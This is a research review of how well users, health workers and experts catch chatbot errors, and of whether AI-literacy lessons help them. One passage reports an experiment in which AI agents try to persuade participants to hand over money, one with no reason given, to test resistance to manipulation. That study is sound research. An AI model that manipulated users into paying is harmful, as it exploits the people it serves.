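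Before the trial, field workers from Khushi Baby, the charity that helped run it, asked ASHABot 374 questions. It answered 299, and the field workers judged 9 of those answers (3%) inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers in the trial would have been wrong. The true number may be higher, because two doctors who rated samples of the chatbot's answers gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%.

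In the interviews, only one ASHA recalled ASHABot contradicting what she knew. This happened twice, and according to the researchers the chatbot was right both times. She believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, whereas ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, and they rejected the correct advice. The interviews include two rejections of right answers and no clear case of an ASHA catching a wrong one. Interviews can miss such cases, and the researchers did not check the logs to see whether ASHAs followed wrong answers. Still, if the estimate of 40 errors is roughly right, most of them probably went unquestioned.

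At first, ASHAs checked ASHABot by asking questions whose answers they already knew, or by comparing its answers with those from handbooks, doctors and nurse-midwives. They consistently found it correct and gradually checked less often. This is a sensible way to learn how reliable a chatbot is overall, but it doesn't help them catch the occasional bad answer. ASHAs also trusted ASHABot more because it sometimes replied "I don't know", which they took as a sign that it admitted its limits. An ASHA who believes this has less reason to doubt the answers it does give.

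ASHABot's welcome messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry, which also increased trust. One ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct." ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than a nurse-midwife if the two disagreed. In the experiment with the four voices, by contrast, the government's name had made ASHAs more careful about wrong answers. ASHABot may have had a different effect because it combined official backing with a friendly manner. Its WhatsApp name described it as a female friend of ASHAs, and its answers did not read like government circulars.

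A wrong answer can also spread beyond the person who asked. One ASHA played a group of 16 or 17 colleagues ASHABot's spoken advice on protecting newborns from heat. She also showed one of its answers to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. The advice seems to have been sound both times, but a mistake would have reached people even less able to spot it.

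The same could happen with tools meant for other purposes. Sehgal and colleagues showed 20 ASHAs a training chatbot intended only for practising difficult conversations. Several suggested asking it for clinical information or playing its voice to reluctant families.

### Pezego and its extension officers

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an app for farmers in Ghana that involves the expert earlier, before its advice on crop pests reaches the user. A farmer photographs the damage and sends a report to a local agricultural extension officer, a government adviser with formal training in farming. An LLM drafts a recommendation using a database of permitted pesticides, and a second automated step checks the draft against the rules. The officer then approves or edits the draft.

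To save time, the app can reuse advice that an officer has already approved. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly. The app then adds a score for location, weighted at 0.6, to a score for how similar the descriptions of the damage are, weighted at 0.4. If the total is at least 0.83, it reuses the old advice. If the location score is perfect, a similarity score of 0.575 out of 1 is therefore enough.

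In a simulation with 1,240 reports, the app reused old advice for 59.6%. The paper is not fully consistent about whether an officer reviews reused advice again, but its description of the workflow suggests only new drafts need review. If so, most farmers would receive advice that an officer had approved for somebody else's field, and an error the officer missed the first time could reach many farms. If the app misidentified a pest, it could also retrieve advice that is correct for a different pest.

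Li and colleagues report that the software finished 95% of simulated requests within 12.9 seconds. This doesn't include the officer's review, so a faster draft helps only if officers can review it promptly. Before they had the app, more than 85% of the officers took hours or days to give a recommendation. The paper doesn't report how long farmers using the new system waited for approved advice in the field.

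That may be difficult, since the 30 officers in the pilot each support about 1,480 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one report a season, an officer would have to review about 1,480 drafts, or roughly 600 if the app reused old advice as often as it did in the simulation. Poor mobile coverage would add to the delay.

The best evidence of how the officers checked drafts comes from 135 draft reports they reviewed in training sessions. They made substantive changes to 19 of them, or 14%. In 16 of the 19, they corrected or added details about pesticides, such as local brand names and dilution rates. They changed safety instructions in nine, and advice on inspecting and weeding fields also in nine. In the drafts they corrected, the officers changed an average of 38% of the words.

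Li and colleagues count the other 116 drafts as correct because the officers accepted them, so we can't tell how many errors the officers missed. The researchers could have measured this by planting known errors among the drafts, or by asking a second expert to review them without seeing the first officer's decision. They did have another LLM judge the same reports, and it flagged 16 of the 19 that the officers had changed. But they scored it against the officers' decisions, so this test can't reveal missed errors either.

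Experts probably miss some errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions alone and then with an LLM's advice. Those who were right on their own resisted wrong advice only 64.6% of the time. They resisted 92% of wrong answers that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of those with a citation that they judged to support the answer. This is a concern for Pezego, whose drafts draw on official pesticide rules, and for the proposal to add guideline citations to chatbots for ASHAs. The officers may find it even harder to resist a wrong draft than the doctors did, because they see the draft before they commit to an answer.

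The other evidence on Pezego comes from surveys. The 30 officers said it was important to be able to edit the advice, and nearly half apparently reported noticing mistakes by the AI. Most of the 36 surveyed farmers who had used the app said it had saved most of their crops. The researchers asked the farmers how comfortable they were with mobile apps, but not about their schooling, and didn't test anyone's reading or digital skills.

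The farmers strongly agreed that an officer's approval made them trust the advice more, but this does not measure whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. Their trust could even make them check less. As an illustration, officers might let through 35% of wrong drafts, roughly the rate at which the doctors gave up right answers for wrong advice, and farmers might accept 59% of the wrong advice they see, as the ASHAs did. Farmers would then act on about 21% of all wrong drafts. If the officer's approval led them to accept everything, they would act on 35%, which is still well below the 59% they would act on without an officer.

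## Whether more skilled users do better

Skilled users tend to catch more errors than unskilled ones, but they still miss many. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, even radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience chose the right category less than half the time. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than knowledge of AI, but there is little sign that either helps people recognize when they are wrong.

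### True and false headlines

The idea that digital skill protects people from false information predates chatbots. In *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments*, Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in late 2020 on 1,341 American social media users who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person saw about two dozen headlines on politics or covid, half of them true. A randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would share it.

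The researchers measured digital literacy in two ways. People rated their familiarity with internet terms and their comfort with technology, on questions that earlier research had linked to success at finding information online. They also answered a factual question about how Facebook decides which news to show them. The survey did not test reading or numeracy.

Both measures predicted how well people told true headlines from false ones. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on either measure was about 0.22 or 0.23 standard deviations above average at telling them apart. On its own, a link of that size accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people in this ability. A quiz on how the news works predicted it slightly better, at 0.29 standard deviations.

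Digital literacy made no clear difference to what people said they would share. They said they would share 40% of the true headlines and 36% of the false ones, and the gap was not reliably wider for more digitally literate people. *Digital Literacy Doesn’t Stop the Spread of Misinformation*, the researchers' article in Scientific American, suggests that people scrolling through social media often forget to ask whether a story is true.

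The researchers asked the accuracy group to look for false headlines, so those participants didn't have to become suspicious on their own. Chatbot users get no such prompt, so the sharing group may be the better guide to everyday use. However, someone asking a chatbot about a dose has a stronger reason to care about the truth than someone sharing a headline.

### Tested and self-rated knowledge of AI

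In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) examined whether a test of AI literacy or a self-rating better predicts how well people work with a chatbot. Their test has 20 multiple-choice questions on generative AI, which produces text or images. They gave it to 83 students of medicine, nursing and other health subjects, who also rated their own skill with ChatGPT and took a short test of chart reading.

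The students then studied three charts about how two nurses handled a simulated ward. They wrote a short account of the nurses' work and answered six questions, first alone and then with new data and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations the chatbot-assisted score rises for each one-standard-deviation increase in one measure, with the other three held constant.

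| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Link with the chatbot-assisted score |
|---|---|---|
| Chart reading | Test | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of generative AI | Test | 0.22 |
| Score on the task without the chatbot | Test | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Skill with ChatGPT | Self-rating | −0.16 (not significant) |

Students who knew more about AI did better with the chatbot, but those who only thought they were good with it did not. The first result is fairly uncertain because there were so few students, and the true coefficient could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.43. The experiment also had no planted errors, and a student could score well by asking better questions or reading the charts without help, so the result doesn't show that knowledge of AI helps people reject wrong answers.

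The test covers several kinds of knowledge, some more useful for checking than others. Jin and colleagues tried an early version on 200 students. About 72% said they would check an AI summary of a research paper against the paper itself, but only 27% correctly identified that an LLM produces text by predicting the next word, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So most of these students knew what to do about a doubtful summary without knowing how the system works. However, choosing the right answer in a quiz is easier than doing the checking, and few of the chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey reported doing it.

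Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found 13 AI literacy questionnaires based on self-rating and only three based on performance. Many published findings about "AI literacy" are therefore about how people rate themselves.

### Overestimating one's score with ChatGPT

One of those findings appears to contradict the result from the students. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 American adults 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once for each question, and they rated their confidence in every answer. At the end, they estimated how many questions they had got right.

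Participants who used AI got 12.98 questions right on average, compared with 9.45 for a much larger group who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. They thought they had got 16.5 right. The gain and the overestimate were both about 3.5 points, though the paper describes them as three and four points respectively.

The average participant scored slightly below the 13.65 that ChatGPT averaged alone. More than half scored above that average, but nobody got more than 16 right. If scores without AI follow a bell curve, about six people in an unaided group of this size would be expected to get 17 or more. This comparison is rough because the two samples were recruited separately, but it suggests that ChatGPT helped most people while leading some of the strongest reasoners to accept wrong answers they could have corrected.

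Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On average, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no guide at all. This matters more for user oversight than the error in the total, because a user who feels equally sure of every answer can't tell which ones to check.

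The researchers ran a second experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. Participants could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly, but the AI users still overestimated theirs, according to Dolan's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025). One likely reason is how they used the AI. Chat logs showed that most users rarely sent more than one message per question, and often just pasted the question in and accepted the reply, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT).

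*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 participants, did not find that AI distorts self-assessment. People in every group underestimated their score on a final test of six questions. Confidence tracked correctness about as well in the group with only an AI assistant as in the group without AI (0.70 and 0.75 on the measure that was 0.62 for the law-school questions). Six questions per person allow only a rough comparison, but the result is some evidence against a general rule that using AI makes people unable to see their mistakes.

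Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI, with low and high scorers overestimating themselves about equally. In the raw averages, however, the 110 people with the lowest scores overestimated by 4.5 points and the 22 with the highest by 1.7. These results are compatible because a low score is partly bad luck, which by itself makes low scorers look more overconfident, and the researchers used a statistical model to try to remove that effect. But because ChatGPT supplied most of the answers, a high score is weak evidence of the user's own ability, so this experiment is a weak test of whether more able people know their limits better.

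### Whether the two studies conflict

In the law-school experiment, people with higher AI literacy reportedly judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire called SNAIL, on which people rate their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. HIIT therefore describes the overconfident users as those who "considered themselves more AI literate".

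Of the three ratings, only technical understanding was linked to larger overestimates. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. The correlations for critical appraisal (0.10) and practical use (0.05) were not significant. None of the ratings predicted how many questions people got right or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

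The apparent conflict with the GLAT study comes mostly from how AI skill was measured. In both experiments, people's ratings of their own AI skill did not predict how well they did with a chatbot. The GLAT study's positive result came from a knowledge test, which Fernandes and colleagues did not use. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a student who does better with a chatbot because she knows more about AI can still overestimate her score.

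Self-rating may even have produced the link with overestimation, because people who rate their understanding of AI generously will probably rate their logic generously too, whatever they know about either. Neither study both tested people's knowledge of AI and asked them to estimate their scores, which researchers would have to do to find out whether real knowledge of AI makes people overconfident.

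### Experienced radiologists

Knowledge of the subject has a clearer effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The researchers grouped the radiologists by experience and did not test their knowledge of AI.

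If a radiologist rejects a wrong suggestion but then chooses another wrong category, the rating still counts as incorrect. The last column therefore shows only a minimum for discernment.

| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Discernment, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
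| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. A hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the AI was working properly would see little difference between beginners and experts. The groups differed when the AI was wrong, but even the experts' ratings were then incorrect more than half the time. The expert group was small, with five people, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

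The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may overstate the harm done by bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the first figure, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings affected no patients.

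*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does include the missing comparison. Nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) on brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced doctors went from 18 to 14, and very experienced doctors stayed at 19. Experience therefore seems to protect against being misled by at least some false alarms, though each figure is based on only 30 readings.

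Even professionals may find it harder to notice what an AI has left out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Missing these cancers is an error of omission, like the missed events in Skitka's flight simulator.

Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why, but the doctors may have rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions.

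Using AI might also gradually weaken the skills experts need to check it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, since a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

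### Giving up "I don't know"

A user who knows little about a subject could still avoid errors by recognising this and declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that an LLM was likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did.

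In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. With AI available, those figures fell to 6% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
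| Second study, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second study, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third study, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third study, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth study, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth study, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, much as an AI summary appears above search results. Across the unpaid groups, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%). Since they also answered more questions, some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI.

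Payment recovered roughly a third of the lost accuracy. Paid participants asked for advice less often in the two studies where they had the choice, and they more often got the answer right despite the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. The partial recovery fits that conclusion, but most of the loss remained, and the payments were too small to show whether higher ones would remove it.

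Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the third study, paid participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and therefore got 76% wrong. Declining all six questions would have lost them nothing, but they lost about 36 cents, while those without AI lost about 3 cents.

They seem to have been overconfident. In the second study, access to AI raised confidence on a 0 to 100 scale from 30 to 76 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones. Answering is a good bet for someone who really is 74% sure.

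Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't have known that, and most people are used to chatbots that are usually right. Some newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with a reliable AI. If the AI were reliable, answering more often would usually be an improvement, though users would still have no warning when it failed.

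The experiments did not compare people by literacy, numeracy or knowledge of AI, so they can't show whether more skilled users keep their doubts for longer.

### Which skill helps most

Of the three skills, subject knowledge has the most support. It is the only one researchers have directly linked to rejecting wrong AI advice, in the experiments on mammograms and brain scans. Two studies also compared it with another skill. Knowing how the news works predicted how accurately people judged headlines slightly better than digital literacy did, and chart reading predicted the students' scores slightly better than knowledge of AI did. Neither difference is large enough to rely on alone, but both are consistent with the aircraft experiment, where people who were good at identifying aircraft followed AI advice less.

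The evidence that knowledge of AI helps is weaker. Among 83 students, those who knew more about AI tended to score better. But such knowledge may also be associated with more reliance on AI, since in the nine-country experiment, people with a modest background in AI followed its advice slightly more than people with none. Doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when an LLM gave them wrong advice, though that trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

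A person who lacks the other two skills would benefit most from knowing their own limits, because that could prompt them to ask somebody else. The studies give little reason to expect skilled users to know theirs. In the law-school experiment, people who rated their AI literacy highly were no better than others at telling which of their answers were wrong. Changing the situation did affect people's behaviour. Payment made them decline more often in some of the film experiments, and the reflection prompt in Ren's experiment made students less likely to accept wrong advice.

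People often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. The woman with the paracetamol syrup would benefit more from knowing that syrups come in two strengths than from knowing how an LLM predicts words, but if she knew everything relevant about children's medicines, she wouldn't need to ask. She can learn one such fact about one medicine, although weak reading slows her down, but she can't do this for every question she might ask a chatbot.

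Building expertise is also a slow way to reduce errors. If the radiologists used an AI that was right 90% of the time and responded to it as they did in the experiment, its wrong suggestions would lead to about 8 incorrect ratings per 100 mammograms among the inexperienced readers and 5.5 among the very experienced ones. Raising the AI's accuracy from 90% to 93% would reduce the inexperienced readers' errors to about the experts' level without the 15 years of practice.

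## Lessons in how chatbots fail

Lessons on how chatbots work and fail can make people more cautious, but there is little evidence so far that they help people tell wrong answers from right ones. In an Estonian experiment, pupils who had read a short lesson about ChatGPT accepted slightly fewer of its wrong answers than pupils who hadn't, a difference that may be due to chance. They also rejected nearly twice as many of its right answers. A two-hour workshop in France worked better, though it mostly taught pupils to notice incomplete answers rather than false ones.

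### The case for teaching

If skilled users catch more errors, an obvious remedy is to teach everyone else. A user who can check an answer doesn't have to depend on others, such as a nurse-midwife who takes 31 hours to reply or a company that decides which questions its chatbot may answer. The user can also apply the skill to other chatbots, whoever makes them.

In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) call calibrated trust "fundamentally a learning problem". They argue that people can trust a system to the right degree only if they know roughly what it can do, when it is likely to succeed and how it fails. People who don't know this go by superficial cues or by what they already thought of AI. They want pupils to learn by doing, for example by sorting animal cards by hand, drawing their sorting rules as a tree and then programming the rules.

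*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar case for teaching the general public, and legal duties to promote AI literacy rest on the same idea. The paper recommends lessons that are engaging, open to everyone and suited to what each user already knows.

Both papers offer arguments, but neither tests a lesson. Experiments can test one, and randomly assigning people to get the lesson avoids a weakness of the studies that compared people who already differed in knowledge, since those people may have differed in other ways too.

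### Four minutes of reading in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment with 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19. Nineteen, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT predicts the next word, what it gets wrong, how to check its answers and how to write prompts. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described ChatGPT's strengths. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

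The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong for four of them. Pupils could accept ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others. The researchers didn't test the pupils' reading, numeracy or knowledge of AI, but they asked how much better informed the pupils felt after reading.

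| | With the lesson | Without the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Discernment | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. With so few pupils, the lesson's true effect on wrong answers could be anywhere from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful effect, and the fall in discernment could be due to chance.

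If the rates in the table are right, the lesson does more harm than good for most purposes. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, pupils who had taken the lesson would catch about 0.7 more of the 10 wrong answers in every 100 than pupils who hadn't, but would also reject about 16 more of the 90 right ones. The lesson would be worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer were over 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be the case for a child's dose of paracetamol, but not for a benefit claim or most homework.

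The simplest explanation for the extra rejections seems to be that the lesson made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru find the rejections hard to explain, arguing that general distrust should also have reduced pupils' use of wrong answers. That use did fall by 7 points, and the study is too small to show that general distrust would have produced a larger fall. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) found a similar pattern among 234 people. An exercise in finding an AI's errors made them rely on it less overall, but did not make their reliance more appropriate.

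The Estonian lesson may have encouraged this. Pupils read that ChatGPT makes mistakes unpredictably and states them with confidence. This is true, but it gives pupils a reason to doubt every answer without helping them tell which ones are wrong. The lesson also recommended asking the same question several times and asking ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, but pupils couldn't do either during the test because they had only a screenshot.

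Pupils could nevertheless have caught some of the errors by reading the solutions closely, without any knowledge of LLMs. In one solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another, it gave a girl's age as 6, although the puzzle listed the possible ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, and 21 pupils accepted that answer.

Pupils took an average of 1.6 minutes to decide on each of ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they had taken the lesson. Those who spent longer on wrong answers rejected more of them, but those who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of those. Telling pupils to slow down therefore might not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones either.

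Even when pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers, they usually didn't find the right ones. They chose the correct alternative 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most of them needed help with the puzzle itself, which a lesson about chatbots couldn't provide.

### Lessons that say when to be careful

Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced overreliance by explaining that an AI model does worse on data unlike its training data.

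In 2022, Chiang and Yin went on to test full tutorials on machine learning with members of the public who were using a model's predictions to make decisions. Some tutorials made people more selective about when to rely on the model, but only if they were already good at the task. This is discouraging for user oversight, since the people who most need help spotting a model's errors are usually those who know least about the task.

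It is hard to say why these experiments and the Estonian one had different results, because they differed in several ways. The Estonians were school pupils reading ChatGPT's worked solutions, while Chiang and Yin's participants weren't pupils and were using a model's predictions. The most plausible explanation is that Chiang and Yin told people when the model was likely to fail. Someone who knows that a model has learned from one kind of case can be careful with other kinds. Chatbot users can seldom tell when to be careful, because they can't see what the chatbot learned from, and it answers familiar and unfamiliar questions equally fluently.

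Missing information in a question is one sign that a chatbot may answer badly, and users can spot it themselves. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop built around this sign at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and rewrote the prompt if necessary. They saw straight away whether their predictions were right, which the Estonian pupils never did.

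AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap* describes an earlier study of 63 French pupils who used ChatGPT without any lessons. They rated 71.4% of its low-quality answers as clear and useful, and only 22% of the pupils asked any follow-up questions.

Two days after the workshop, 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 hadn't. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers didn't tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out important information.

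| | With the workshop | Without the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a prompt with information missing | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were more likely to replace the bad prompts, but they used the good ones about as often as other pupils. The gap between the first two rows is 23 percentage points with the workshop and 12 or 13 without it, though the difference between these gaps isn't statistically significant. Whether the prompt had been good also had a significantly larger effect on workshop pupils' judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. This comes closer to showing better discernment than anything in the Estonian results.

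The workshop addresses a problem seen in the British medical trial, where users often left out a symptom that would have changed the advice. A pupil who has learned to ask "what does the chatbot need to know?" might later mention that a headache came on suddenly. However, the French pupils could compare the prompt with the full problem on paper, whereas a patient has no such sheet and has to know that the detail matters.

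The bad prompts tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, which are easier to suspect than confident false ones. Clerc and colleagues say that neither their workshop nor their measures covered checking facts against other sources. They also had to assign whole classes by timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker than average, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

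### Resisting persuasion and trusting less

A lesson can also change behaviour without improving judgment. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), American adults played the part of an LLM in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers and chose the response that would earn the higher reward, and they learned how such systems can persuade and manipulate. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

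Each of the 274 participants then dealt with one of three AI agents. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money without giving a reason, and the third recommended hotels, including some labelled as "Featured". People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If the agents had persuaded half of the comparison group, they would have persuaded about 37% of the role-players. The result is only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

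Refusing to give money to a stranger with no cause is usually wise, while refusing to give to a charity merely isn't a mistake. Fan and colleagues counted both as success, so they measured resistance to AI rather than discernment. They offer some evidence that participants distinguished between the requests. Among people who paid, role-players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did (an average of $71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the role-play affected who refused, so the two groups of payers may not be comparable.

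The role-players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for the comparison group's self-ratings, but the researchers didn't test either group's literacy. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, and the role-play didn't reduce it significantly more than the history video did. More educated participants were no harder to persuade than less educated ones.

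Other researchers tested only whether people learned the material. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 people tutorials on ideas such as fairness and bias in language models, some of them with interactive simulations. The simulations taught these ideas effectively, but people who understand what bias means may still not notice that a particular answer is wrong.

Teaching can also increase reliance. The registered plan for a study of programmers (2026) describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read some facts about AI handed 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions to it. The AI in that experiment improved people's results on average, so relying on it more was sensible. Whether a lesson should raise or lower trust depends on how good the AI is, so a change in trust is a poor measure of whether the lesson worked.

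The study of programmers, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, did separate good advice from bad. Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues predicted that programmers with higher AI literacy would take less of an AI's bad coding advice and be readier than others to take good advice afterwards. They reasoned that these programmers would know why an AI goes wrong. For example, a coding assistant that can't see a data file may invent plausible names for its columns. A programmer who understands this can give the assistant the names next time, but others may conclude that it is useless.

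According to OwnYourAI's summary under the same title, the study involved 542 American programmers, and those with higher AI literacy relied less on the AI's advice, especially when it was flawed. The journal BISE lists the study among its *Registered Reports*, whose methods it reviewed before data collection, so the researchers couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people reject bad advice, which the GLAT study of health students couldn't show. But nobody taught these programmers anything as part of the study, so those who know more about AI may also be better programmers. Knowing how to program is probably the best protection against bad code.

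### Practice with a helpful chatbot

Even if lessons have only small effects, people might learn to spot errors by working with an AI for long enough. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants first judged alone whether news headlines and images were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot.

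People were 21% more accurate at finding fake news with a chatbot's help, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI's impact on cognitive ability*. But the lab also reports that they didn't necessarily get better at judging news without the chatbot, and that some got worse the more they used it. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* compares this to how GPS has weakened people's sense of direction.

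In any group of 67 people, some will do worse at the end by chance, so the comparison with GPS may go too far. The lack of general improvement is more informative, because participants had repeated practice and a chatbot that was usually helpful. However, they practised judging news, not the chatbot. People used to a helpful chatbot may even check it less, as the health workers using ASHABot did.

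### Who took the lessons, and how long the effects lasted

| Study | What counted as success | When the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Accepting fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones | Straight after the lesson |
| Clerc and colleagues | Replacing bad prompts, asking follow-up questions and judging answers well | Two days later |
| Fan and colleagues | Being persuaded less often, for good causes or bad | In the same session |
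| Rani and colleagues | Judging news correctly without help | Over four weeks |

The longest gap between a lesson on chatbots and a test of its effect was two days, in the French study. But people may need the lesson months later, when a chatbot gives them a wrong dose or deadline. The month-long study tracked the effects of using a chatbot, so it can't show how quickly people forget a lesson.

Few people in these trials probably had very weak basic skills. The Estonians were about to finish secondary school, and Fan and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific. No trial seems to have taught adults with weak reading or little schooling how chatbots fail and then measured how many wrong answers they accepted. For older adults, the closest evidence is the Stanford work on lateral reading, which only a minority went on to use frequently. The Stanford videos taught people to check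 websites, but the same habit would help with a chatbot's answers.

A written lesson may be especially unsuitable for weak readers. The Estonian text took good readers more than four minutes, and slow readers would need longer. Many people will also skip a lesson they didn't ask for. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils, about a fifth of those who received the lesson, because they had spent less than 30 seconds on it. Excluding them may have made the lesson look more effective than it was, because equally hasty pupils could remain in the comparison group.

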